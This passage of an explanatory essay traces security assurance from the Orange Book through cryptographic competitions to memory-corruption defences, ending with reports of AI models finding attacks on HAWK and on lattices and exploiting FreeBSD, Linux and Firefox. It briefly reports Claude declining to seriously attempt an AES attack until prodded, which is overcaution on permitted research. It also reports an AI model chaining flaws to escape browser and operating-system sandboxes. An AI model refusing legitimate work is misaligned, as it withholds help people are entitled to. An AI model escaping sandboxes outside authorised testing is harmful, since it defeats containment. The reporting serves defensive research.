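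The American centre accepted only American products, so European governments wrote their own criteria, and companies that sold in both places had to pay for two evaluations. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that Lipner dates to 1999, replaced both sets. It separated a product's security features from the thoroughness of the checks, so a buyer could ask for simple features with very thorough checks. The Defense Department formally cancelled the Orange Book in 2002.

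The first Common Criteria evaluations were much like the old ones, with many design documents and frequent rulings on wording. Meanwhile, independent researchers had begun to publish flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others. The member countries eventually decided the detailed examinations brought no benefit and switched to narrow tests of specified features. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's main purpose, was not worth its cost.

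Certification itself continued. In 2014, 17 countries carried out Common Criteria evaluations and nine more accepted the results. The European Union began applying its own certification scheme, based on the Common Criteria, in February 2025.

### What outlived the classes

The Orange Book's vocabulary lasted best. The term "trusted computing base" spread in the late 1970s, partly because engineers could not agree on what belonged in a security kernel. A scheduler, for example, which decides whose program runs next, does not check access, but a faulty one can leak information. The new term set no limit on size, so it was easier to apply but less demanding. The Orange Book did, however, require a small and simple base from class B3 upward. The concept of a reference monitor also lasted, though perhaps mostly as something people cite.

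Logging went from a C2 requirement to normal practice. The criteria required each entry to record the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded, and modern logs contain much the same. Lipner grants that the C2 features are now common, but he leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

Mandatory access rules, which users can't override, have outlasted the military policy they were designed to enforce. In 2014 Lipner could name only a few products that used them, including Trusted Solaris and SELinux, and thought these products served mainly specialised national security work. But Android also adopted SELinux, so the rules now run on billions of phones, where they restrict even programs with full administrator rights. They mostly keep programs away from each other's data and from sensitive parts of the system, rather than keeping Secret files from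 people without clearance.

### Were the high classes sound?

Schaefer defended the classes about twenty years later, writing that essentially nothing on the market offered protection equal to Multics at B2, and that the Common Criteria had made things worse by letting everyone assemble their own requirements. He thought slow, overcautious evaluation had driven manufacturers away. The VAX kernel fits this account, since its developers believed it would pass evaluation and Digital dropped it for lack of buyers.

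The poor record of evaluated products under attack is only weak evidence against him. Of the 76 Orange Book ratings, 60 were C2 or B1, classes that required relatively little proof of good construction. But so few people used the higher-rated systems that their record can't show how well they would have resisted many determined attackers. Schaefer helped write the criteria and Lipner cancelled a product built to meet them, so each has some stake in his own account.

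The commercial explanation is incomplete, because technical problems with the secrecy rules also gave customers good reasons to stay away. People could barely use email, some programs needed exemptions, and some channels were impossible to close. The case for the high classes is much stronger on how engineers built the systems, with a protected core, a reviewed design and serious attempts to break in. But under the Orange Book, a manufacturer who wanted credit for careful construction also had to adopt the secrecy rules.

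## Cryptography: short-lived algorithms and long-lived methods

Under the Orange Book, a government centre decided which products deserved trust. Cryptographers, who design ways to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them, came to rely on public testing instead. They publish an algorithm, let anyone attack it, and replace it when somebody succeeds. Many of their algorithms have lasted only ten or twenty years, but the ways of testing them have changed much less.

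### Ciphers and hash functions since 1977

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key. DES keys had 56 bits, so there were 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. Officials disputed the estimate for years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

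NIST had already begun to look for a successor. It called for designs in 1997, considered 15, and in 2000 chose one by two Belgian cryptographers. Their design became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, with keys of at least 128 bits.

Hash functions have had a similar turnover. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. To sign a document digitally, people sign its fingerprint. An attacker who can produce a collision, which is two files with the same fingerprint, can ask someone to sign a harmless contract and then attach the signature to a harmful one.

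| Algorithm | Published | Break | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1997: volunteers' computers found a key by trying them; 1998: a single machine did | 2005 |
| MD5, a hash function | 1992 | 2004: Chinese researchers published collisions | 2011: the internet's standards body ruled it out for signatures |
| SHA-1, a hash function | 1995 | 2005: an attack on paper; 2017: an actual collision | 2014: NIST barred US agencies from signing with it; 2030: deadline for ending all use |

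Attackers can exploit a broken algorithm until it is withdrawn. In 2008 researchers used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012, eight years after the first MD5 collision, investigators found that the Flame spyware had used another MD5 collision to pass as Microsoft software.

Finding a file that matches a given fingerprint, known as a preimage attack, has proved much harder than finding a collision. Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*, a February 2017 survey, covers 21 hash functions. It lists nine as unsafe against collisions, all from before 2000, and only one, Snefru from 1990, as unsafe against preimage attacks.

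Part of the reason is that finding a file to match a given *n*-bit fingerprint (a preimage attack) takes about 2ⁿ attempts, but finding any two files that match each other (a collision) takes only about 2ⁿᐟ², because every new file can match any earlier one. For MD5, which has 128-bit fingerprints, these figures are 2¹²⁸ and 2⁶⁴. Cryptographers then found shortcuts that reduced the collision figure to 2²⁴, about 17 million attempts, while the best preimage attack in the survey still needs 2¹²³. Some designers have used this difference. The signature scheme SPHINCS, for example, needs only resistance to a kind of preimage attack, so a new way of finding collisions would not break it.

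### The post-quantum submissions and SIKE

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met agree on a secret or check each other's signatures. A large quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states, could break most of the public-key systems in use today. In 2016 NIST asked for post-quantum cryptography, meaning replacements that would resist such a computer, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions.

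*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts how many of the submissions had been broken by November 2023. It counts a submission as broken only if an attack on its smallest version clearly takes less work than searching for a 128-bit AES key, and it counts doubtful cases as unbroken.

| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
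| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

Researchers broke 21 submissions in the first round. The submissions NIST then chose have been broken at a higher rate than the 20 unbroken ones it rejected, of which only two have been broken since. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have done this badly less than 1% of the time. But the calculation treats each break as independent, and he acknowledges that four closely related submissions were broken together. He suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its choices attracted more attackers. If the second explanation is right, some of the rejected designs look sound only because few people have tried to break them. Bernstein also co-designed several of the submissions, so he had a stake in how NIST chose.

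SIKE was one of the ten. It let two people agree on a secret. Each took a hidden path between elliptic curves (curves whose points can be added together), and each had to publish where their path sent certain points so that both would arrive at the same secret. In July 2022 NIST picked SIKE for a fourth round of study. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover the hidden path from those published points. Their program broke the smallest version in about ten minutes on one processor core, and other researchers later broke a much larger version in 11 seconds.

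The attack used the "glue-and-split" theorem from 1997. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022) called it embarrassing that the mathematics was so old. Public review works only if the right people take part, and for more than ten years almost nobody working on SIKE's underlying scheme connected it with this theorem. No publicly known method solves the problem of finding a path without the extra points. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still includes SQIsign, a signature scheme from the same branch of mathematics.

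### Secret designs

Kerckhoffs's rule requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A user can change a stolen key quickly, but replacing a design means replacing every device that contains it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design is the same idea.

The MIFARE Classic chip card, introduced in 1994, shows what can happen when a cipher is kept secret. People used the card to open doors and pay fares in London and the Netherlands. In 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz polished away the chip layer by layer, photographed the circuits and worked out much of the cipher. Its weaknesses included a short 48-bit key, and within months researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen could clone cards. The manufacturer sued to stop them from publishing and lost.

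TETRA, a European radio standard from 1995, carries police and emergency traffic in many countries. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue announced that it had extracted the secret ciphers from a radio. One of them, TEA1, took an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits, so an ordinary computer could try every reduced key within minutes. The standards body then decided to publish the ciphers.

Secrecy kept public researchers from studying MIFARE's cipher for 13 years and TETRA's for 28. Nobody knows whether intelligence agencies or criminals broke either cipher sooner. Two famous failures can't show how often secret ciphers fail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) keeps some of its ciphers secret, but it also employs many people to attack them. Few companies can do that, so most designers can get enough competent attackers only by publishing.

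### Security as a game

People need to agree on what counts as a successful attack before they can say whether one succeeded. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced definitions that cryptographers now usually write as a game between an attacker and a referee. A common game for ciphers goes as follows.

1. The referee picks a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker asks for encryptions of any messages it likes.
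3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, such as "sell" and "hold".
4. The referee flips a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the result.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which message the referee chose.

The attacker's advantage is |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the probability of a correct guess. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always guessing correctly gives 1. The cipher is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an advantage noticeably above 0.

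Suppose a cipher always turns the same message into the same result. The attacker asks for an encryption of "sell" in step 2, compares it with what the referee hands over in step 4, and always wins, however strong the cipher is. The same weakness is dangerous in practice because an eavesdropper could tell when a broker repeats an order. Secure encryption therefore has to include a new value each time, so that repeated messages give different results.

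The game mentions no algorithm or machine, so cryptographers can apply it to ciphers not yet invented. They can also strengthen it by letting the attacker ask the referee to decrypt any message except the one under test. HILA5's designers claimed that their first-round submission was secure in this stronger game, and researchers disproved the claim with fewer than 6,000 requests. A similar attack worked on another submission, LEDAkem, but Bernstein did not count it as a break because LEDAkem's designers had never claimed that protection.

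### Proofs by reduction and their limits

A reduction is a proof that anyone who can break a system can also solve a problem that people believe is hard. One encryption scheme relies on a function *F* that uses a secret key to turn any 128-bit number into another. To encrypt a 128-bit message, the sender picks a random number *r*, computes *F*(*r*), combines it bit by bit with the message, and sends the result together with *r*.

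Suppose an attacker wins the game with advantage *ε* after seeing *q* other encryptions. A tester can use this attacker to guess whether a sealed box contains *F* with a secret key or a table of random numbers. The tester plays the referee, encrypts with the box, and answers "*F*" whenever the attacker guesses correctly.

If the box holds random numbers, they hide the message completely unless the same *r* happens to come up twice, which has a probability of at most *q*/2¹²⁸. The attacker can then do hardly better than a coin flip. If the box holds *F*, the attacker is right with probability ½ + *ε*/2. The tester can therefore tell the two boxes apart, and if *δ* is the difference between the probabilities of answering "*F*" in the two cases, then

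*ε* ≤ 2*δ* + *q*/2¹²⁸.

Even after a trillion encryptions (about 2⁴⁰), the last term is only 2⁻⁸⁸. So if nobody can tell *F* from random numbers, nobody can win the game. The proof uses no other fact about *F*. AES can serve as *F*, which adds one more small term. If AES fails, engineers can replace it with another function and keep the proof.

One objection is that such a proof only moves the risk. Bernstein argued this in detail in *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, June 2026). He mainly criticised ML-KEM, also known as Kyber, which NIST has standardised for agreeing on secret keys. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

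One of his complaints is about loose bounds. If the 2 in the formula above were 2⁴⁰, the attacker's advantage could be a trillion times larger than *δ*, and the proof would guarantee much less. ML-KEM's designers concede that their proof is loose but don't say by how much. Bernstein used a gap of this kind in FrodoKEM, another lattice system, to show that an attacker who collects 2⁴⁰ encrypted messages could feasibly decrypt one of them. FrodoKEM's designers then changed the system.

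He also objects that some theorems apply only to larger systems than the ones people use. For example, lattice cryptographers often cite a proof that random cases of their problem are as hard as the worst cases of another problem. The most careful version of a proof like this, for a simpler type of lattice, doesn't apply even at 10,000 dimensions, and ML-KEM's lattices have at most 1,024.

Finally, the assumption behind a proof can be false. An influential 2012 proof assumed that problems on "ideal" lattices, which have a lot of internal structure, are hard. Bernstein thinks attacks have since undermined that assumption so badly that no expert would now rely on it.

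A definition can also leave out something that matters. The designers of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, claimed that it had protections beyond resistance to forgery. Some of the games that define these protections let the attacker register its own public key. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refutes the claim by constructing bad keys that HAWK's checking program accepts. And as in the Orange Book's class A1, the proof covers the design but not the software.

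Nobody has measured whether systems with security proofs fail less often than systems without them. Bernstein notes that supporters of proofs rely on anecdotes, and that a well-known critical survey lists failures of "provably secure" systems without counting failures of systems that lack proofs. A reduction clearly does show attackers and reviewers where to look. A cryptographer who reads the proof above knows to study *F* and the random numbers.

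### Competitions and replaceable algorithms

IBM designed DES with advice from the NSA, and the reasons for many of its details stayed secret for years. In the AES competition, the designers published their reasoning and attacked each other's entries. NIST used the same format for the new hash function SHA-3 and for post-quantum cryptography. It started the SHA-3 competition in 2007, while the existing SHA-2 family was still sound, because a sudden break of SHA-2 would have been a disaster for digital signatures.

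A spare algorithm is of little use if nobody can install it. Aurora's *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes* advises anyone who uses hashes to label data from untrusted people to plan to change the function every few years. Secure web connections make this fairly easy, since the browser and the server first agree on which algorithms to use. Git, the program most software developers use to track changes, was built around SHA-1, and its developers released experimental support for another function only in 2020, three years after the SHA-1 collision.

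A system that supports several algorithms must make them easy to remove as well as easy to add, because an attacker may be able to force the use of a weak one. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and servers into agreeing on weak 512-bit keys, a leftover from American export rules of the 1990s. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that secures web connections, removed many old options for this reason.

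Another approach is to use two algorithms at once, so that an attacker has to break both. Many websites already combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, and Bernstein compares the older layer to a seat belt. This is defence in depth, and it works to the extent that the two algorithms rest on unrelated mathematics.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK reached the third round of NIST's competition for additional signature schemes in May 2026. It was fast and had short signatures. Its designers disguised a very regular lattice, and the secret key undid the disguise.

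Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, report that the scheme's designers had already amended one of its original assumptions after other researchers broke it. Van Gent and Pulles also proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry of the lattice could halve HAWK's security bits, but they did not find a way to obtain such a symmetry from the public key.

Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026), the model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the work. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, explains the attack in three steps.

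1. Compute from the public key a new lattice in which the hidden symmetry is one of the shortest vectors, meaning one of the points nearest the origin.
2. Find all the shortest vectors. For HAWK-256, the smallest size, there are 258, and a simple test leaves only two.
3. Use either of these to recover a working secret key.

The second step takes the most computation, because the work of finding shortest vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. For HAWK-256, the search is now in 129 dimensions instead of the 211 the designers had expected. This reduced the estimated work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and the researchers recovered a key in a few hours on one server.

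The estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁸ operations today, but HAWK-512 no longer met NIST's minimum for its competitions, which was about 2¹⁴³. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July. One of them, Léo Ducas, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that a secure version is possible but too inefficient to compete. No product had to change, because HAWK was still a candidate.

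### Structured lattices and the undisclosed weaknesses

Two further announcements followed within a week of each other, and they concern different systems.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the type used in ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the view of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance. The attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the running time from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an exponential running time of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

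The constants matter in practice. The panel estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, vastly more than known attacks need. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so the improvement doesn't apply directly to how they scale. The panel still expects better versions of the attack soon. It advises continuing the move to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest practical security level, and building systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly.

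The second announcement came on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

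On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are not publishing their methods and have not named the affected systems, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses resemble the one in HAWK, which made an attack practical at the smallest size, or the lattice result, which has no practical use yet.

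Between these two statements, on 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its own post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster.

### Whether faster attacks strain the method

Public competitions are supposed to lead to withdrawals like HAWK's. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. By his account, the AI model sped up a process that was already working.

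Cryptographers trust an algorithm partly because it has survived years of attack, but HAWK had survived two years of expert review before a model broke it in 60 hours. A long record against human attackers is now weaker evidence of security. Such a record can also discourage attackers, including AI models. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against AES, Claude declined to try seriously because so many people had studied the cipher. After some prodding, it made an attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the full 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack remains wholly impractical.

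Checking has become a bottleneck. Claude found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key. Claims made by people need checking too. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) proposed a much more damaging attack on HAWK in June, but it depended on four unproved assumptions. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes testing that attack with AI models over about 48 hours and finding that one assumption failed. Nelson's team corrected its paper ten days after posting it. Saarinen expects conferences to start requiring proofs that a computer can check, which would help with theorems but not with assumptions that nobody can prove.

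Cong Ling, one of the team, wrote afterwards that AI had outpaced his group twice, and he imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every human-designed system. Results so far are more mixed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing AI models, five models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes but only 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones in the harder tier. Anthropic's lattice research also found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the case for using them.

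Secrecy may be the more serious problem. AI companies have a good reason to withhold attacks on systems in use, just as people who find software bugs often keep quiet until a fix is ready. But designers learn from published attacks, and the public can't judge an algorithm's record if the best attackers don't publish their results. The review group asked AI companies to report which systems they attacked, how much effort they spent and which systems resisted. Most of that would reveal little to an attacker, and it would restore some of the value of survival as evidence that a system is secure.

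Replacing an algorithm also takes much longer than discovering its weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. US agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish the rest. If NIST keeps to its deadline, SHA-1 will disappear from government use 25 years after the first published attack on it.

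## Defences against memory corruption

Engineers who protect software against memory corruption have mostly kept their old defences and added new ones, whereas cryptographers replace an algorithm when it breaks. Memory corruption happens when a program writes data over a part of memory that it was using for something else. Anderson's 1972 planning study, the source of the reference monitor, already described the problem. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, used memory corruption to spread across the early internet.

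### A buffer overflow in nine letters

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a name. Memory is like a row of numbered boxes that each hold one number. Computers store letters as numbers too, such as 90 for a capital Z.

1. A program reserves boxes 100 to 107 for a name of up to eight letters. Box 108 holds the number 40, the place in the program where work should continue after it has stored the name. This number is called the return address.
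2. A user types nine letters, ABCDEFGHZ.
3. The program copies them without counting. The first eight letters fill boxes 100 to 107, and the Z goes into box 108, which now holds 90.
4. The program finishes with the name, looks in box 108 and continues at 90 instead of 40.

An accidental ninth letter usually crashes the program, but an attacker can choose the letter to control what the program does next. In the classic attack, the input also contains the attacker's own instructions, and the false return address makes the program run them.

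The memory check that Saltzer and Schroeder described keeps a program out of other programs' memory, so it doesn't stop a program from damaging its own. The mistake is common in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, because the programmer has to keep track of how long the data is. Multics suffered from it much less because its programmers mostly used PL/I, in which text has a declared length, and its hardware could block data from being run as instructions. Systems written in C spread largely without either protection, and engineers spent decades adding them back.

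### Five defences and the attacks that followed

| Defence | Early version | Arrival on ordinary devices |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 1998: StackGuard, for Linux | 2004: Windows XP Service Pack 2 |
| Non-executable memory | 1997: a Linux patch by the programmer known as Solar Designer | 2004: Windows XP Service Pack 2 |
| Address randomisation | 2001: PaX, a set of Linux patches | 2007: Windows Vista |
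| Control-flow integrity | 2005: a Microsoft Research design | 2014: an update to Windows 8.1 |
| Memory tagging | 2015: Oracle's SPARC M7 processor | 2025: Apple's iPhone 17, switched on by default |

A stack canary is a secret number placed between the buffer and the return address. In the example, the canary would occupy box 108 and the return address box 109. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, so the program checks the canary before using the address and stops if it has changed. Attackers responded by exploiting flaws that let them write to one chosen box without touching the boxes before it, and by overwriting other values that the canary didn't cover.

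Non-executable memory separates data from instructions by preventing the processor from running anything in a data region. Attackers could no longer supply their own instructions, but they could still make the program run instructions it already contained. Solar Designer published an attack of this kind about two months after releasing his own patch for non-executable memory. In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed that attackers could combine short fragments of a program's code to make it do almost anything.

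An attacker who wants to reuse a program's code has to know where it is in memory. Address randomisation puts the parts of a program in different places each time it starts. Early versions had few places to choose from. In 2004 Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server with 65,536 possible locations and found the right one in less than four minutes on average. Newer processors allow far more locations, so attackers began to look for a second flaw that would reveal an address.

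Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can jump, even if the attacker knows every address. The compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, works out the legitimate destinations of each jump, and the program stops if it is about to jump anywhere else. Attackers can still change the program's data without diverting its jumps, for example by altering the value that records whether a user is an administrator.

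Memory tagging catches many bad writes, whatever they would overwrite. On Arm processors, each 16-byte block of memory gets one of 16 tags, and the program's reference to that block carries the same tag. The processor compares the two tags at every access. If the tags are random, a stray write matches by luck one time in 16, and a mismatch can crash the program and alert someone. An attacker therefore wants to learn the tags first, and in 2024 researchers showed that some Arm processors leak them.

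### Languages that rule out the mistake

In a memory-safe language such as Java, Python or Rust, a buffer's length is stored with it, and the program checks each write against that length. Writing a ninth letter to an eight-letter buffer would cause an error instead of overwriting the memory next to it. Java and Python have made these checks since the 1990s, but they also find and free unused memory while a program runs, which makes them awkward for the core of an operating system. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, doesn't need to do this because its compiler rejects code that might use memory after freeing it.

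Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in Rust and left most of the old C and C++ in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

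By then Android contained roughly five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for its C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. One vulnerability is too few to give a reliable ratio, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if they had missed nine others, the rate for C and C++ would still be 500 times as high. Google (2022) had found none in the first 1.5 million lines of Rust and correctly predicted that this would not last.

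Rust also saved work. Google's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and reviewing Rust code took about 25% less time. Some of the 1975 principles had been set aside because of their cost, so a protection that saves developers work has a better chance of staying in use.

Rust's guarantee doesn't fully cover code marked as unsafe, where programmers take over part of the checking themselves. Operating systems need such code to control hardware directly and call old C code, which Rust's ordinary rules don't allow. About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is unsafe. The flaw that Google found was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library.

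Google fixed the buffer overflow before release, and on many phones an older kind of defence would have stopped an attack anyway. Android's default memory allocator, the code that hands out memory to programs, puts inaccessible regions around large buffers. The overflow ran into one of these regions and crashed the program instead of corrupting its memory. Not every Android manufacturer uses this allocator, though Google is trying to make it compulsory.

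### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In spring 2026 Anthropic set Claude Mythos Preview to attack widely used software with each system's defences switched on. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws. The paper could describe very few because more than 99% of them were still unfixed, so outsiders could not check most of the results when it was published.

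One flaw they did describe had been in FreeBSD, a descendant of Unix, for 17 years. A file-sharing service checked only that incoming data was no longer than 400 bytes before copying it into a buffer with room for 96, so up to 304 bytes could be written past the end of the buffer. Anyone on the internet who could reach the service could use this to take full control of the machine without a password.

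A canary would normally have blocked this. But FreeBSD's compiler settings added canaries only to functions with buffers of text characters, and this buffer held whole numbers. FreeBSD also did not randomise the location of its kernel, the core of the operating system. Non-executable memory did not stop the attack, which reused the kernel's own code. Carlini and colleagues admit they might have assumed from reading the code that a canary made the flaw harmless. They learned otherwise because the model built a working attack.

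Linux held up better against remote attacks. Mythos Preview found several flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's defence in depth. The result is good evidence that layered defences can work, though it comes from testing one model in April 2026, and later models may do better.

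The layers gave less protection against someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases the model combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of Linux. In a separate test, the researchers gave it 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked promising and exploited more than half of those. One attack that combined several flaws took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

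Browsers add a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a hijacked program can reach. Anthropic found that an earlier Claude model's attacks on Firefox worked only with the sandbox removed. Mythos Preview combined four flaws in one browser attack and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to assemble complete attacks had concerned them most.

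Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. The flaw lay in an unsafe operation and could let a customer's virtual machine write into the host computer's memory. The model could not turn this into a working takeover, though crashing the host would have been easy.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues conclude from these tests that defences that work mainly through friction may become much weaker, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, such as address randomisation and non-executable memory, to remain important.

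Address randomisation is an odd example of a barrier, because it looks a lot like friction if a second flaw is enough to get past it. The same article explains how Mythos Preview used one flaw to locate the Linux kernel in memory and another to change it. It also mentions a case in which the kernel deliberately revealed one of its addresses to ordinary programs.

Address randomisation can be called a hard barrier against an attacker with only one flaw. Someone who can write to the kernel's memory but can't read it doesn't know where to write, and repeated guessing is little help because a wrong guess may crash the machine. An attacker with a second flaw that reveals the address can get past randomisation with some extra work. Whether it is a hard barrier therefore depends on the threat model as well as the mechanism. Non-executable memory is weak for a different reason. It prevents attackers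 from running code they have injected as data, but they have known since 1997 how to attack without that step.

If an attack requires several flaws, reducing the number of flaws makes the other defences more effective. Suppose an attacker needs four flaws and has an independent 1 in 2 chance of finding each. The chance of finding all four is 1 in 16. If safer code cuts each chance to 1 in 4, the total falls to 1 in 256. Vander Stoep similarly argues that a high density of flaws undermines a sound design because attackers can combine them.

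### Proofs for 123 libraries

Much of the world's software is old C code that nobody will rewrite soon. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), published by Anthropic with the verification company Theorem, describes another way to make such code safer. The two companies used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Claude's no-crash proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzing can only sample inputs, since there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned these tests into statements that a program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. A small program inside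 the proof tool Rocq checked Claude's proofs. It rejects any proof with a faulty step, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort behind CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct in 2005, at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. Claude's proofs may be longer than necessary, but the work clearly saved expert time.

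Proofs that take less work could also make guarantees easier to renew. A proof about machine instructions applies to one type of processor, and engineers have to redo much of it for the next. Researchers first proved the operating system kernel seL4 correct in 2009, but Proofcraft (2026) completed the kernel's security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026, after finishing earlier parts in 2024 and 2025. If AI models can do such work in weeks, users of a new processor would not have to wait years for a guarantee.

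Anthropic and Theorem's proofs cover RISC-V processors, which are easier to describe mathematically than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Both projects worked on the finished machine code, so their proofs don't require trusting the compiler.

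The proofs still leave out a lot. OpenNET lists programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program is running, and unexpected hardware behaviour, which has invalidated proofs before. The property proved is also modest, since a library that ignored its input and exited immediately would pass a simple no-crash test.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that deciding what to prove therefore becomes the hard part. Their employer sells verification services, but others have had the same experience. In the project described in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people spent most of their time making Claude's definitions clear enough to audit. Mistakes can also enter below the level that a proof covers. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug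 in a lower layer, though Symbolic Software is a critic of the library's developers.

### Were the older defences worth building?

All five defences are still in use, including canaries after 28 years, but none was enough by itself for long.

Vander Stoep writes that layered protections slowed down software and developers and still gave too little assurance. The protections may also have delayed the move to safer languages by making C and C++ tolerable. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* envisions proofs replacing the race to fix one flaw after another, but Galois sells formal verification and so has an interest in that future.

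But for most of this period, engineers had no practical replacement for C in an operating system, and billions of devices needed protection. The defences forced attackers to find several flaws where one used to be enough, and they probably helped stop Mythos Preview from breaking into Linux over the network. On this evidence, they were worth building. The critics' claim that they delayed safer languages cannot be tested.

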